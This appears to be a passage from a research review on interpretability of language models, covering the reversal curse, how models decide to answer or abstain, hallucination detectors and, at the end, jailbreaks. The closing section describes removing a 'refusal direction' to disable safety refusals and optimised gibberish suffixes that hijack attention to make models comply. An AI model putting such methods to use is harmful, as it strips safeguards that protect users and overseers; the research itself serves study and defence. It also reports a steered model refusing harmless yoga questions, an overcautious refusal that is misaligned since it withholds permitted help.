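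If this explanation is correct, reversal accuracy should be higher with position encodings that better preserve the attention. On ten-token sequences, accuracy was 99.8% with the encoding expected to preserve attention best, 43.1% with a common alternative, and 11.5% with one that also makes the stored weight depend on position. A one-layer left-to-right model scored 0%.

The two word orders share the link from B to A. The link from A to B is a different weight, $Y_{B,A}$, which the model learns when B is hidden. Jeon's account of how the repair works is therefore compatible with Coda-Forno's finding of two entries.

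If a model stores the two directions of a fact as separate entries, correcting one could leave the other out of date. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in diffusion models, where an edit to a fact can fail to take effect when the question comes from the other side. Its remedy is to install the new fact from both sides. A developer who had looked only at accuracy on reversed questions would have had little reason to expect the edit to fail.

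### Whether the knowledge is missing

Newer models still do worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they could not reliably recall 25 to 33% of them across different wordings and directions. In multiple choice, the models did as well on reversed questions as on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have encoded the facts but fail to recall them.

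The results fit both this and the view that training never creates the reverse link, although the two seem to conflict. The test for encoding runs in the forward direction, since the model reads the passage and supplies the name that comes later. Multiple-choice questions include the right answer in the prompt, so a model that cannot get from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Tom Cruise can still consider each option, recall that Cruise's mother is Pfeiffer, and choose him. The model would then have the fact but be unable to retrieve it directly from Pfeiffer's name.

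Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that models could not recall directly, and it helped especially with reversed questions. Models may do this by generating candidate answers and checking each one in the forward direction, but Calderon and colleagues studied only outputs, so they could not confirm this. The remedy is attractive to developers because it works on facts the model has already learned and doesn't require training on every fact twice.

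### Faulty mechanisms and absent ones

A faulty mechanism exists but produces the wrong result, or produces the right result where the rest of the model cannot use it. For example, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that a model computed the correct sum in a layer too high for its error check to use.

The same tools are of little use when the mechanism is absent. Removing a component can uncover a suppressed answer but cannot create a link from Bob to Alice. Activation patching requires a run that contains the right answer. For a reversed fact, the obvious source is a prompt that already names Alice, so copying activations from it would give the model the answer.

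Before looking for a circuit, researchers can often tell whether a model failed to find an answer or found it and then suppressed it. In the experiments with invented facts, the right name was no more probable than a random one. If the model had found the name and suppressed it, the suppression would have had to cancel the support for the name almost exactly across repeated runs. Researchers could also use a probe or logit lens to check the middle layers for traces of the name.

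A model can also partly learn a link. If it has read both "Alice's husband is Bob" and a few sentences that mention Bob first, it may have a weak reverse link, and amplifying it could help. The celebrity questions probably include some cases like this and others where the link is missing altogether, so we cannot tell from the average accuracy of 33% which remedy a particular question needs.

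## How a model decides to answer or say it does not know

A model that never learned the link from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Tom Cruise can still avoid a false answer by saying it does not know. Chat models sometimes do this and sometimes guess. According to the leading account of one kind of hallucination, a chat model declines to answer by default, and internal features for familiar people and things switch that default off. In this account, the model hallucinates when these features switch the default off even though it does not know the answer.

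### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that could play this role, working mainly with Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the models complete statements about each one, such as where a player was born or who directed a film. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two of these attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels are rough, because a model can guess a city's country correctly or fail to recall a fact about a familiar singer.

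They then applied sparse autoencoders to the vector at the last token of each name and recorded which features were active. Each feature $j$ received a separation score,

$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}},$$

where $f_j$ is the share of unknown or known entities on which the feature is active. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. Swapping the two terms gives the score for known-entity features. To find features that work for any kind of name, the researchers ranked each one by its lowest score across players, films, cities and songs. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers, and scores in Gemma 2 2B peaked at around layer 9.

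The top unknown-entity feature in that model was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The top known-entity feature was active on the real versions. The later words of a famous title are easy to guess, but in ordinary web text the features' activity had almost no correlation with token probability (0.067 at most), which suggests that they don't only track how predictable the text is. The features were less reliable on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of these songs and the known-entity feature on 6%.

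### Steering on unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour by asking the chat version of each model 100 questions about unknown entities and counting how often it declined for lack of information. Gemma 2 2B declined almost every time when they added the unknown-entity direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Adding the known-entity direction reduced abstention only slightly.

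The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, not the chat model. The base model had learned only to continue text, so chat training seems to have connected an existing recognition signal to declining to answer.

However, the steering added a direction about twice as long as the model's own vector at those layers, so it outweighed everything else there. Gemma 2 2B did not know the basketball player Leo Barnhorst, and when asked where he was born, it answered Berlin without steering. At a strength of 200, it said that it had no access to such information. At 500, within the range used in the main experiment, it called him a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 the text began to break down.

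Results at such strengths show that the direction can make a model decline, but not that it usually does. A second experiment is better evidence of normal use because it added nothing to the model's activations. The researchers edited every weight matrix in Gemma 2 2B that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction, and the model declined far less often.

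The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the known-entity direction did not reduce abstention.

### Attention to the name

The known-entity and unknown-entity features also influence whether the model looks up facts. In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy attributes from there to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one later head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors". The later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased their attention to unknown names.

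Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature with ten random ones, using 100 prompts. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the chosen feature had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

| Model | Known-entity feature raises attention | Unknown-entity feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

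In Gemma 2 9B, the second-ranked unknown-entity feature did succeed in nine comparisons. This is weaker evidence than success with the first-ranked feature would be, because testing more features gives more chances of finding one that works.

Reduced attention could explain why a model fails to retrieve facts about a name, but not why it then responds that it does not know instead of guessing.

### Declining as the default

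Lindsey and colleagues proposed an explanation of how a model decides whether to answer after tracing a few prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outside the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model replied with an apology that it could find no definite record of an athlete with that name.

In the attribution graph for the apology, features related to sports promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. Features that respond to the chat format activate the "can't answer" group, so the group should be active for every question unless something suppresses it. In a matching question about Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppressed the group, and the model answered "Basketball".

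Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the features' activity. When they boosted the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. But activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The edits that worked also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

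### A familiar name without a familiar answer

They also traced a hallucination that occurred without any editing. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, the model said it could not confidently name one.

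Lindsey and colleagues suspected that Karpathy's name had switched off the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model did not know a title. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. Suppressing them substantially made the "can't answer" features more active and eventually made the model decline. The researchers could therefore use their explanation to predict an edit that turned a false answer into an abstention, which after-the-fact explanations usually don't allow.

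The mechanism is weak because it responds to how familiar a name is, while answering the question requires knowing a particular fact. DeepSeek-V3's false birthdays for Adam Kalai could have a similar cause, but a trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku is not evidence about DeepSeek-V3.

The account of natural hallucination is based mainly on this one case, and the account of the default on three others. Such graphs give insight into only about a quarter of prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues say their published examples are selected successes. These examples don't show what share of the model's false answers comes from misplaced recognition.

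If the account is right, hallucinations should be especially common for names that a model recognises but knows little about, so one way to test it would be to try many such names. Ferrando and colleagues' dataset is poorly suited to this test because they discarded every entity for which the model got exactly one attribute right.

### The commit-abstain margin

Many unanswerable questions contain no unfamiliar name. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied a wider range of them in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of 1,000 questions. The unanswerable questions in the first set, such as those about unsolved problems, have no definite answer. Those in the second set come with a passage that does not contain the answer. Those in the third set take several steps to answer, and the researchers removed a document that the model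 needed.

They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a set of 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and let $\mathcal{C}$ be all other tokens. The commit-abstain margin for a question $x$ is

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x),$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. If the top answering token has a logit of 14 and the top abstaining token has one of 12, the margin is +2 and the model leans toward answering. The sign of the margin agreed with what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

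The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In random pairs containing one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But the margin still favoured answering for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

The models made the opposite mistake about as often. Averaged over the ten models, the margin favoured abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions. For Qwen3.5 9B the figure was 45%, so its rate of unsupported answers was low partly because it tended to abstain in general.

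The measure counts any reply that does not open with an abstention as a commitment, so the 27% is not a hallucination rate either. In one case study, Ministral 3B was given a passage reporting that many of the Labour Party's key figures had lost their seats in the Scottish Parliament. Asked whose key figures had returned to parliament, it replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." This reply is faithful to the passage and corrects the question's premise, but the method treats it as a failure to abstain.

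### Finding the components

The margin is a difference between two logits, so it is a sum of contributions from attention heads and MLP layers. To find which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues took 72 to 87 shortlisted components in each model and multiplied each one's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1.

They first trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. From that starting point, they trained the gates twice more, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close them all. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. If a gate followed the pressure, they treated its component as irrelevant. The remaining circuit contained a median of 5.2% of each model's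 components.

Nguyen and colleagues also added up the contributions layer by layer. Up to about 80% of the way through the network, the running total moved toward answering, even on questions where the model eventually abstained. On those questions it then dropped sharply. On questions the model wrongly answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too little to change the outcome. They conclude that support for answering builds up early, while the signals to abstain arrive late and are often too weak.

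Sometimes the margin comes largely from one layer rather than building up gradually. In another case study, Llama 3B wrongly answered an open research question with a margin of +7.94, and a single MLP layer contributed +8.27.

### Why removing answer-promoting parts produced more answers

If the labels are right, removing commitment-promoting components should make a model abstain more, but it mostly made models abstain less. The table shows how many of the 1,500 test questions switched between being answered and abstained on, averaged over the ten models.

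| Components removed | Changed from abstaining to answering | Changed from answering to abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the commitment-promoting components switched the model to answering on 60% of questions and to abstaining on none. Gemma 3 4B was the only model in which removing them led to more abstention than answering.

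Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Removing them made the margin much worse at separating the two kinds of question, and removing the same number of random components did less damage.

A more specific reason is that the method labels a component by the difference between its average contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions, not by which way it pushes. Suppose a head adds −0.2 to the margin on answerable questions and −2.0 on unanswerable ones. It always pushes toward abstaining, most strongly when abstaining is right. But because −0.2 is larger than −2.0, training tends to keep the head's gate open, and the method labels it commitment-promoting. Removing it would produce more answers, mainly to unanswerable questions. The study's appendix gives the reverse example, a component that adds +0.3 on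 answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. The method labels it abstention-promoting, although it always pushes toward answering.

The labels predicted the components' effects better when the researchers amplified components instead of removing them. Tripling the output of abstention-promoting components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised the share of answerable questions on which they abstained from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models abstained more often without getting better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

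Amplifying components by a factor of up to 1,000 gave further evidence that the abstention signals are weak. Strongly amplifying the components that promote committing to an answer almost eliminated wrongful abstention, but doing the same to those that promote abstention did not eliminate wrongful answers. At that strength, however, one component's output is far larger than the rest of the vector, so the result may have little to do with how the model normally decides.

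### How the accounts fit together

Lindsey and colleagues describe a model that declines to answer unless something stops it, while Nguyen and colleagues describe models that lean toward answering until late in the network. Both could be right about the models they studied, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's default comes from its chat training and other developers may have trained their models differently. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, invented a birthplace for Leo Barnhorst without any steering.

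The two studies also measured different things. The layer-by-layer total counts only direct effects on the two logits, so a known-entity feature that suppresses "can't answer" features would not show up in it until a later component changed those logits as a result. The signal to abstain may exist by the middle layers but only appear in the total near the last layers. To test this, researchers could add an unknown-entity direction at the entity's name and see whether the late components identified by the gates respond.

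Some models can detect an invented name without using that information to abstain. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction in the model's activations at the end of the prompt that perfectly separated invented entities from real ones. Its direct effect on the logits favored a fabricated answer over refusal. For the question "Capital of Norlandia?", the logit lens at layer 25 gave a probability of about 99% to "Nor", the first part of the invented name. The part of the activation vector unrelated to detection, which came mostly from copying the name, was typically about twelve times as large as the detection signal. The model seems to have lacked a connection from detection to refusal, rather than having a default refusal that was switched off.

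### Abstention directions

A model may also abstain because a question is ambiguous or a request is harmful. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared these cases with missing knowledge, mostly in Qwen3-4B. For each reason to abstain, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed as little as possible. "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" asks about a made-up novel, and its partner asks about *Pride and Prejudice*. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because several films have that title, and its partner specifies the 2006 film.

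Averaging the difference between the model's vectors over 64 such pairs gave one abstention direction for each reason. In the middle layers, adding the direction for missing knowledge or for ambiguity made the model abstain more often on unseen questions of that type, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often. Random directions had no clear effect. Directions from closely matched pairs worked better than directions from unrelated sets of questions, probably because the latter also captured differences in topic and style.

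The three directions overlap only slightly. At the layers where they worked best, the cosine between the directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests was 0.19, whereas the cosine between two random directions would typically be within about 0.02 of zero. Because of this overlap, subtracting the harmful-request direction led the model to invent an actress, Emily Lacey, when asked about a character who does not exist.

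*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding the component specific to missing knowledge made a model more likely to cite a lack of information when it declined to answer, while adding the component specific to safety made it more likely to cite safety concerns. This suggests that a shared component may help determine whether the model declines, while the specific components influence the reason it gives.

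These directions control caution rather than accuracy. In Itai and colleagues' experiments, adding them also made the model decline more questions it should have answered. The evaluation recorded only whether the model abstained, not whether its answers were correct. It covered two small models, and the test questions came from the same procedure as the pairs used to find the directions.

### Hallucinations outside these accounts

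None of these accounts explains why a model gives a wrong answer to an answerable question. When Gemma answered "Florida" for Tampa, the question contained no unfamiliar name and gave it no reason to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude such errors. A model can also repeat a common misconception from its training data. The known-entity features could then work correctly, because the model does have a stored answer, even though that answer is false.

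Ferrando and colleagues came closest to covering wrong answers in general. They left out the questions a chat model declined and searched for features whose activity differed between its correct and incorrect answers. In a small Gemma model, the best feature was more active for a random incorrect answer than for a random correct one about 73% of the time. It was also active on phrases such as "under investigation" in ordinary text, so it may represent the idea that something is unknown. Some of the incorrect answers were about unknown entities, and the researchers did not trace how a wrong answer arises. The feature is a possible warning sign, and developers have since built detectors and training methods on findings like this.

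Other hallucinations contradict information in the prompt. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tasks on live websites, along with a list of the actions available on each page. About a third of the model's 2,071 actions were not on the list, and these often involved a search box that the page did not have. The model was apparently following a strategy that the site did not support.

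Aghzal and colleagues found no small circuit behind these errors. Their best adjustment of attention heads and MLP layers corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Steering along a direction from a linear probe corrected 85% and spoiled 7%, but it lost much of its effect when the prompt listed the actions in a slightly different way.

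## Whether the account of hallucination has reduced it

If researchers know how a model decides between answering and abstaining, they may be able to improve that decision. Nguyen and colleagues tried to do this with the commit-abstain circuit. They left each language model unchanged and trained a small separate network to decide whether the model should answer. For each question, the network received the contributions of 16 to 64 circuit components to the commit-abstain margin, along with summary statistics such as their mean. They trained the network on half of the questions, labelled as answerable or unanswerable, and tested it on the other half.

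Averaged over ten models, this abstention policy was correct 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than deciding by the sign of the margin. The share of answerable questions on which the models wrongly abstained fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The table compares the policy with some of the alternatives.

| Basis for the decision | Right choices |
|---|---|
| The model's own margin, above or below zero | 69.2% |
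| Network trained on random components outside the circuit | 69.4% |
| HaMI, a detector trained on full activation vectors | 79.1% |
| Logistic regression on the circuit's contributions | 79.8% |
| Network trained on the circuit's contributions | 81.4% |

The circuit helped the researchers choose components, since choosing the same number at random gained almost nothing. But HaMI came within 2.3 points without using a circuit, and it did better on some models, including Qwen3.5 9B. Most of the useful information is therefore available without knowing which components produced it. The circuit condenses that information into a few dozen numbers. The resulting policy carried over slightly better to two new sets of questions, where it beat HaMI in 19 of 24 comparisons.

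The gain of 12.2 points may overstate the advantage over the margin, because the researchers calibrated the policy's threshold on labelled questions but kept the margin's threshold at zero. The AUC is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a method ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one, and it rose from 0.782 to 0.864.

### More answers, and sometimes more unsupported ones

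A policy can make better choices overall without preventing many hallucinations. The next table gives separate rates for the two kinds of mistake, calculated from the accuracy and recall that Nguyen and colleagues report for each model.

| Why some questions were unanswerable | Unanswerable questions answered: margin | Same, with policy | Answerable questions declined: margin | Same, with policy |
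|---|---|---|---|---|
| No definite answer exists | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| The passage lacks the answer | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| A needed document is missing | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |
| Average | 30% | 25% | 32% | 13% |

The policy mainly corrected excessive caution. It prevented many unsupported answers to questions like those about unsolved problems, but hardly any when a passage lacked the answer. When a document was missing, unsupported answers more than doubled, with increases in nine of the ten models. A developer could set a stricter threshold, but would then lose some of the correct answers the policy had added.

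The eight methods compared also did not include a better prompt or fine-tuning, so the study cannot show that the circuit is the best way to get these improvements.

### Flagging invented details

Researchers can also use internal signals to detect a falsehood while the model is writing it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. They had models write long, detailed answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each detail as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels, and the labelling process caught about 81% of deliberately inserted errors in a test.

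On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe detected invented details with an AUC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.71 and required much more computation. Training small additions to the model's weights along with the probe raised the AUC to 0.90. These additions can change what the model writes, but penalising such changes during training largely prevented this.

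The best probes caught only about 70% of invented details in long answers when they wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried making Llama-3.3-70B stop and abstain whenever the probe's score crossed a threshold. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They consider this trade-off impractical.

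The probes also detected invented details in text written by other models, with an AUC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on their own model's text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) similarly concludes that detection does not require the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. A second model reading the finished text has no access to how the first one decided to answer, so these probes can't depend on detecting a failure in that decision. They may still use something like the known-entity features, because the second model can recognise names too.

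### Problems with the tests

Many published detectors seem better than they are because the test reveals the answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined 22 detection methods on six sets of questions. In four sets, the prompt included both the correct answer and the false one. A simple comparison of their wording, with no access to a language model, scored an AUC of 0.98 on one of these.

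The other two sets contained answers that models had written freely. On one, two probes trained on labelled examples reached an AUC of about 0.91, while methods that did not use labels stayed near chance. One of these probes dates from 2023, before researchers proposed the known-entity and commit-abstain accounts. On the other, RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to supplied documents, no method did significantly better than chance.

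*Grounding Probes* reports much better results on RAGTruth, with an average score of 0.859 across task types. Its probes learned from the benchmark's training set, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained theirs on 400 examples, which may explain some of the difference. The training and test data followed the same labelling rules, so the probes could also have learned the quirks of those rules.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both simple probes and more advanced detectors were close to random outside their training data. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on about 25,000 examples, most of them long answers on varied subjects. These probes worked about as well on unfamiliar medical questions as on familiar material, and they also detected many wrong answers in mathematics. Probes trained only on short answers scored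 about 0.10 lower in AUC on long ones, so the choice of training data seems to matter a great deal.

### Neurons linked to hallucination

A detector based on a few neurons might also show developers what to change. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models each trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They trained a classifier on each neuron's contribution to the answer, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Fewer than 0.1% of the neurons kept a nonzero weight.

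On new trivia questions, these "H-neurons" identified false answers from Llama-3.3-70B with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for an equal number of random neurons. Accuracy was usually good on questions about invented things too, but for Llama-3.1-8B it was only 43.1%, worse than with random neurons.

Amplifying the neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's mistaken objections and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a tendency to comply even at the expense of the truth. They acknowledge that simply suppressing the neurons is not an effective remedy, because developers also have to keep the model helpful.

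Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two small Gemma models. The neurons they found again predicted false answers, but suppressing nine of them in Gemma 3 4B lowered its trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. They treat this as evidence that the neurons affect behaviour, but the effect is small, and a fix would have to raise accuracy. Their scoring counted abstentions as errors, so part of the decline could come from the model guessing less.

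They also doubt that these particular neurons are special. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 were strongly correlated with others that the classifier left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the selection on resampled data produced sets that only partly overlapped.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found that classifiers trained in one field had an average AUC of 0.783 in that field and 0.563 in others. But the tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerabilities in code. Giving a wrong label on such a task is not much like inventing a fact, so it isn't surprising that one set of neurons failed to predict both kinds of error.

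### Internal signals as training rewards

Researchers have tried to make models more truthful by changing their activations since at least 2023, when Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which steers selected attention heads. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, later used internal signals to train Gemma-3-12B-IT (*Features as Rewards*, 2026).

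One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When a claim looks doubtful, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes then score whether the retraction or correction succeeded, and these scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, to make it harder for the model in training to learn to fool them.

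The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of this did not come from changes to the model itself:

- The trained model produced 10% fewer hallucinations when it wrote without help.
- Another 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- The remaining 13 points came from false claims that the retractions and corrections resolved.

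The same monitoring and inserted corrections already produced a reduction of roughly 31% in the original model, without the extra training. The full system also generated 32 possible corrections for each doubtful claim and used the probes to choose the best.

The side effects were small. The trained model made almost as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become less informative. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while most other benchmark scores hardly changed. Inserting many corrections occasionally made the text break down.

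Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes were also much better than Gemma's own written judgements at choosing good corrections. But Gemini labelled the probes' training data, and a similar Gemini procedure measured the final reduction in hallucination, so systematic mistakes in Gemini's judgements could affect both the probes and the measurement. The researchers audited some of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

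This is stronger evidence of a practical benefit than the work on individual neurons, because the system reduced false claims in answers to new prompts with little harm elsewhere. However, the system required only that the model's activations contain information about whether a claim is true, which probes could learn to extract from labelled examples without an explanation of how hallucinations arise.

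### The reward for guessing

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) attributes hallucination to training and evaluation. Pretraining teaches a model to produce plausible text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let the model infer them. The paper proves, under simplified assumptions, that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. Better post-training can reduce the problem, but developers usually choose between models using benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

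Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only if its expected score is positive:

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is always worthwhile. A one-point penalty makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a three-point penalty only above 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question and using this scoring in the main benchmarks, so that a model that abstains when its confidence is low no longer scores lower than one that guesses.

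In a test of a simple way to reduce hallucinations, each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained when it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table gives approximate rates, with the rates of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct, with the check | Wrong answers | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
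| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The consistency check removed a third to two-thirds of the wrong answers and much less than half of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues tested abstention on the same benchmark but with an older, weaker model, so the comparison is only rough. The check also requires running the model three times, whereas a probe adds almost no computation.

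Telling the models about a one-point penalty also improved their scores under that penalty without any other change. GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. When told about penalties of three or nine points, however, all four models were still too confident in their answers and scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment used existing models, so it doesn't show how much a model would improve if developers trained and selected it under the new scoring.

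### Whether the two accounts compete

The incentive account explains why developers end up with models that guess, while the mechanistic accounts explain how a finished model makes a particular guess. Both could be true, since training that rewards guessing could produce weak abstention signals, or known-entity features that switch off abstention too easily. Gao and colleagues make a similar connection, because the neurons they found could already predict hallucinations in models that had only been pretrained. This shows that the signal appears early, but not that the pressure Kalai and colleagues describe produced it.

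The two approaches could work together. The scoring rule's penalty determines how confident a model should be before it answers, but the model still has to estimate its chance of being right. Internal signals can improve that estimate, as the increase in AUC from the commit-abstain circuit suggests. Better incentives alone might make a model abstain more often without helping it identify which answers are false.

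Methods that don't rely on understanding the mechanism have an early lead in reducing hallucination in practice. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. The effective remedies they list include web search and other tools, consistency checks, and training from human feedback, none of which requires knowing which components make a model answer.

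Researchers could test the connection directly by training two copies of a model, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without. If the incentive account explains the weak abstention signals, those signals should be stronger in the copy trained with the penalty. If that copy hallucinated less but its late layers and known-entity features behaved the same as in the other copy, the existing circuit accounts would not explain the improvement.

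## Jailbreaks, refusal and the defences that followed

Chat models also refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a failure of this refusal. Unlike with other known failures, people deliberately look for new jailbreaks, often as soon as a defence blocks the old ones. A fix therefore has to work against attacks that nobody has invented yet, including attacks aimed at the fix.

### The refusal direction

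The idea of a refusal direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction that largely controlled whether the model refused. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, for example, Gemma 7B would not list the physical benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

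Arditi and colleagues also examined attacks that use a computer search to find a string of apparent gibberish that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. These strings suppressed the refusal direction. Discovering this direction probably helped attackers more than defenders at first, because anyone with access to a model's weights could use it to disable refusal with little effect on the model's other abilities.

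If the refusal direction largely determines whether a model refuses, the signal along it will usually be weak when the model complies, whatever the attack did. Saying that a jailbreak suppresses the direction therefore doesn't explain much, and researchers still had to find out how attacks weaken it.

### Strings that dominate attention

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) generated 1,200 gibberish strings against Gemma2-2B-it, a small Google model. They optimised each string for one harmful request, then tried the strings on 741 requests. Most worked on at least a few other requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60% of the requests.

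A chat prompt ends with a few standard tokens that mark the start of the model's reply. When the researchers blocked attention from the attack string to these tokens, the attacks consistently failed. Blocking attention from the string to other parts of the text stopped them only occasionally. The researchers then paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests. Copying the attention output at those tokens from each successful run into its failed counterpart made most of the failed attacks succeed.

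To measure the string's influence, they split the attention output $Y$ at the last token before the reply into parts that come from different stretches of the prompt. If $Y_T$ is the part that comes from the string, its share is

$$D_T = \frac{\langle Y_T, Y\rangle}{\|Y\|^2}.$$

The shares of all the tokens add up to one, so a string with a share of 0.9 leaves 0.1 for the harmful request and everything else. In the upper half of the layers, the optimised strings contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other endings, including a handwritten jailbreak. In some layers they supplied nearly all of the output and the request supplied almost none, an effect Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking.

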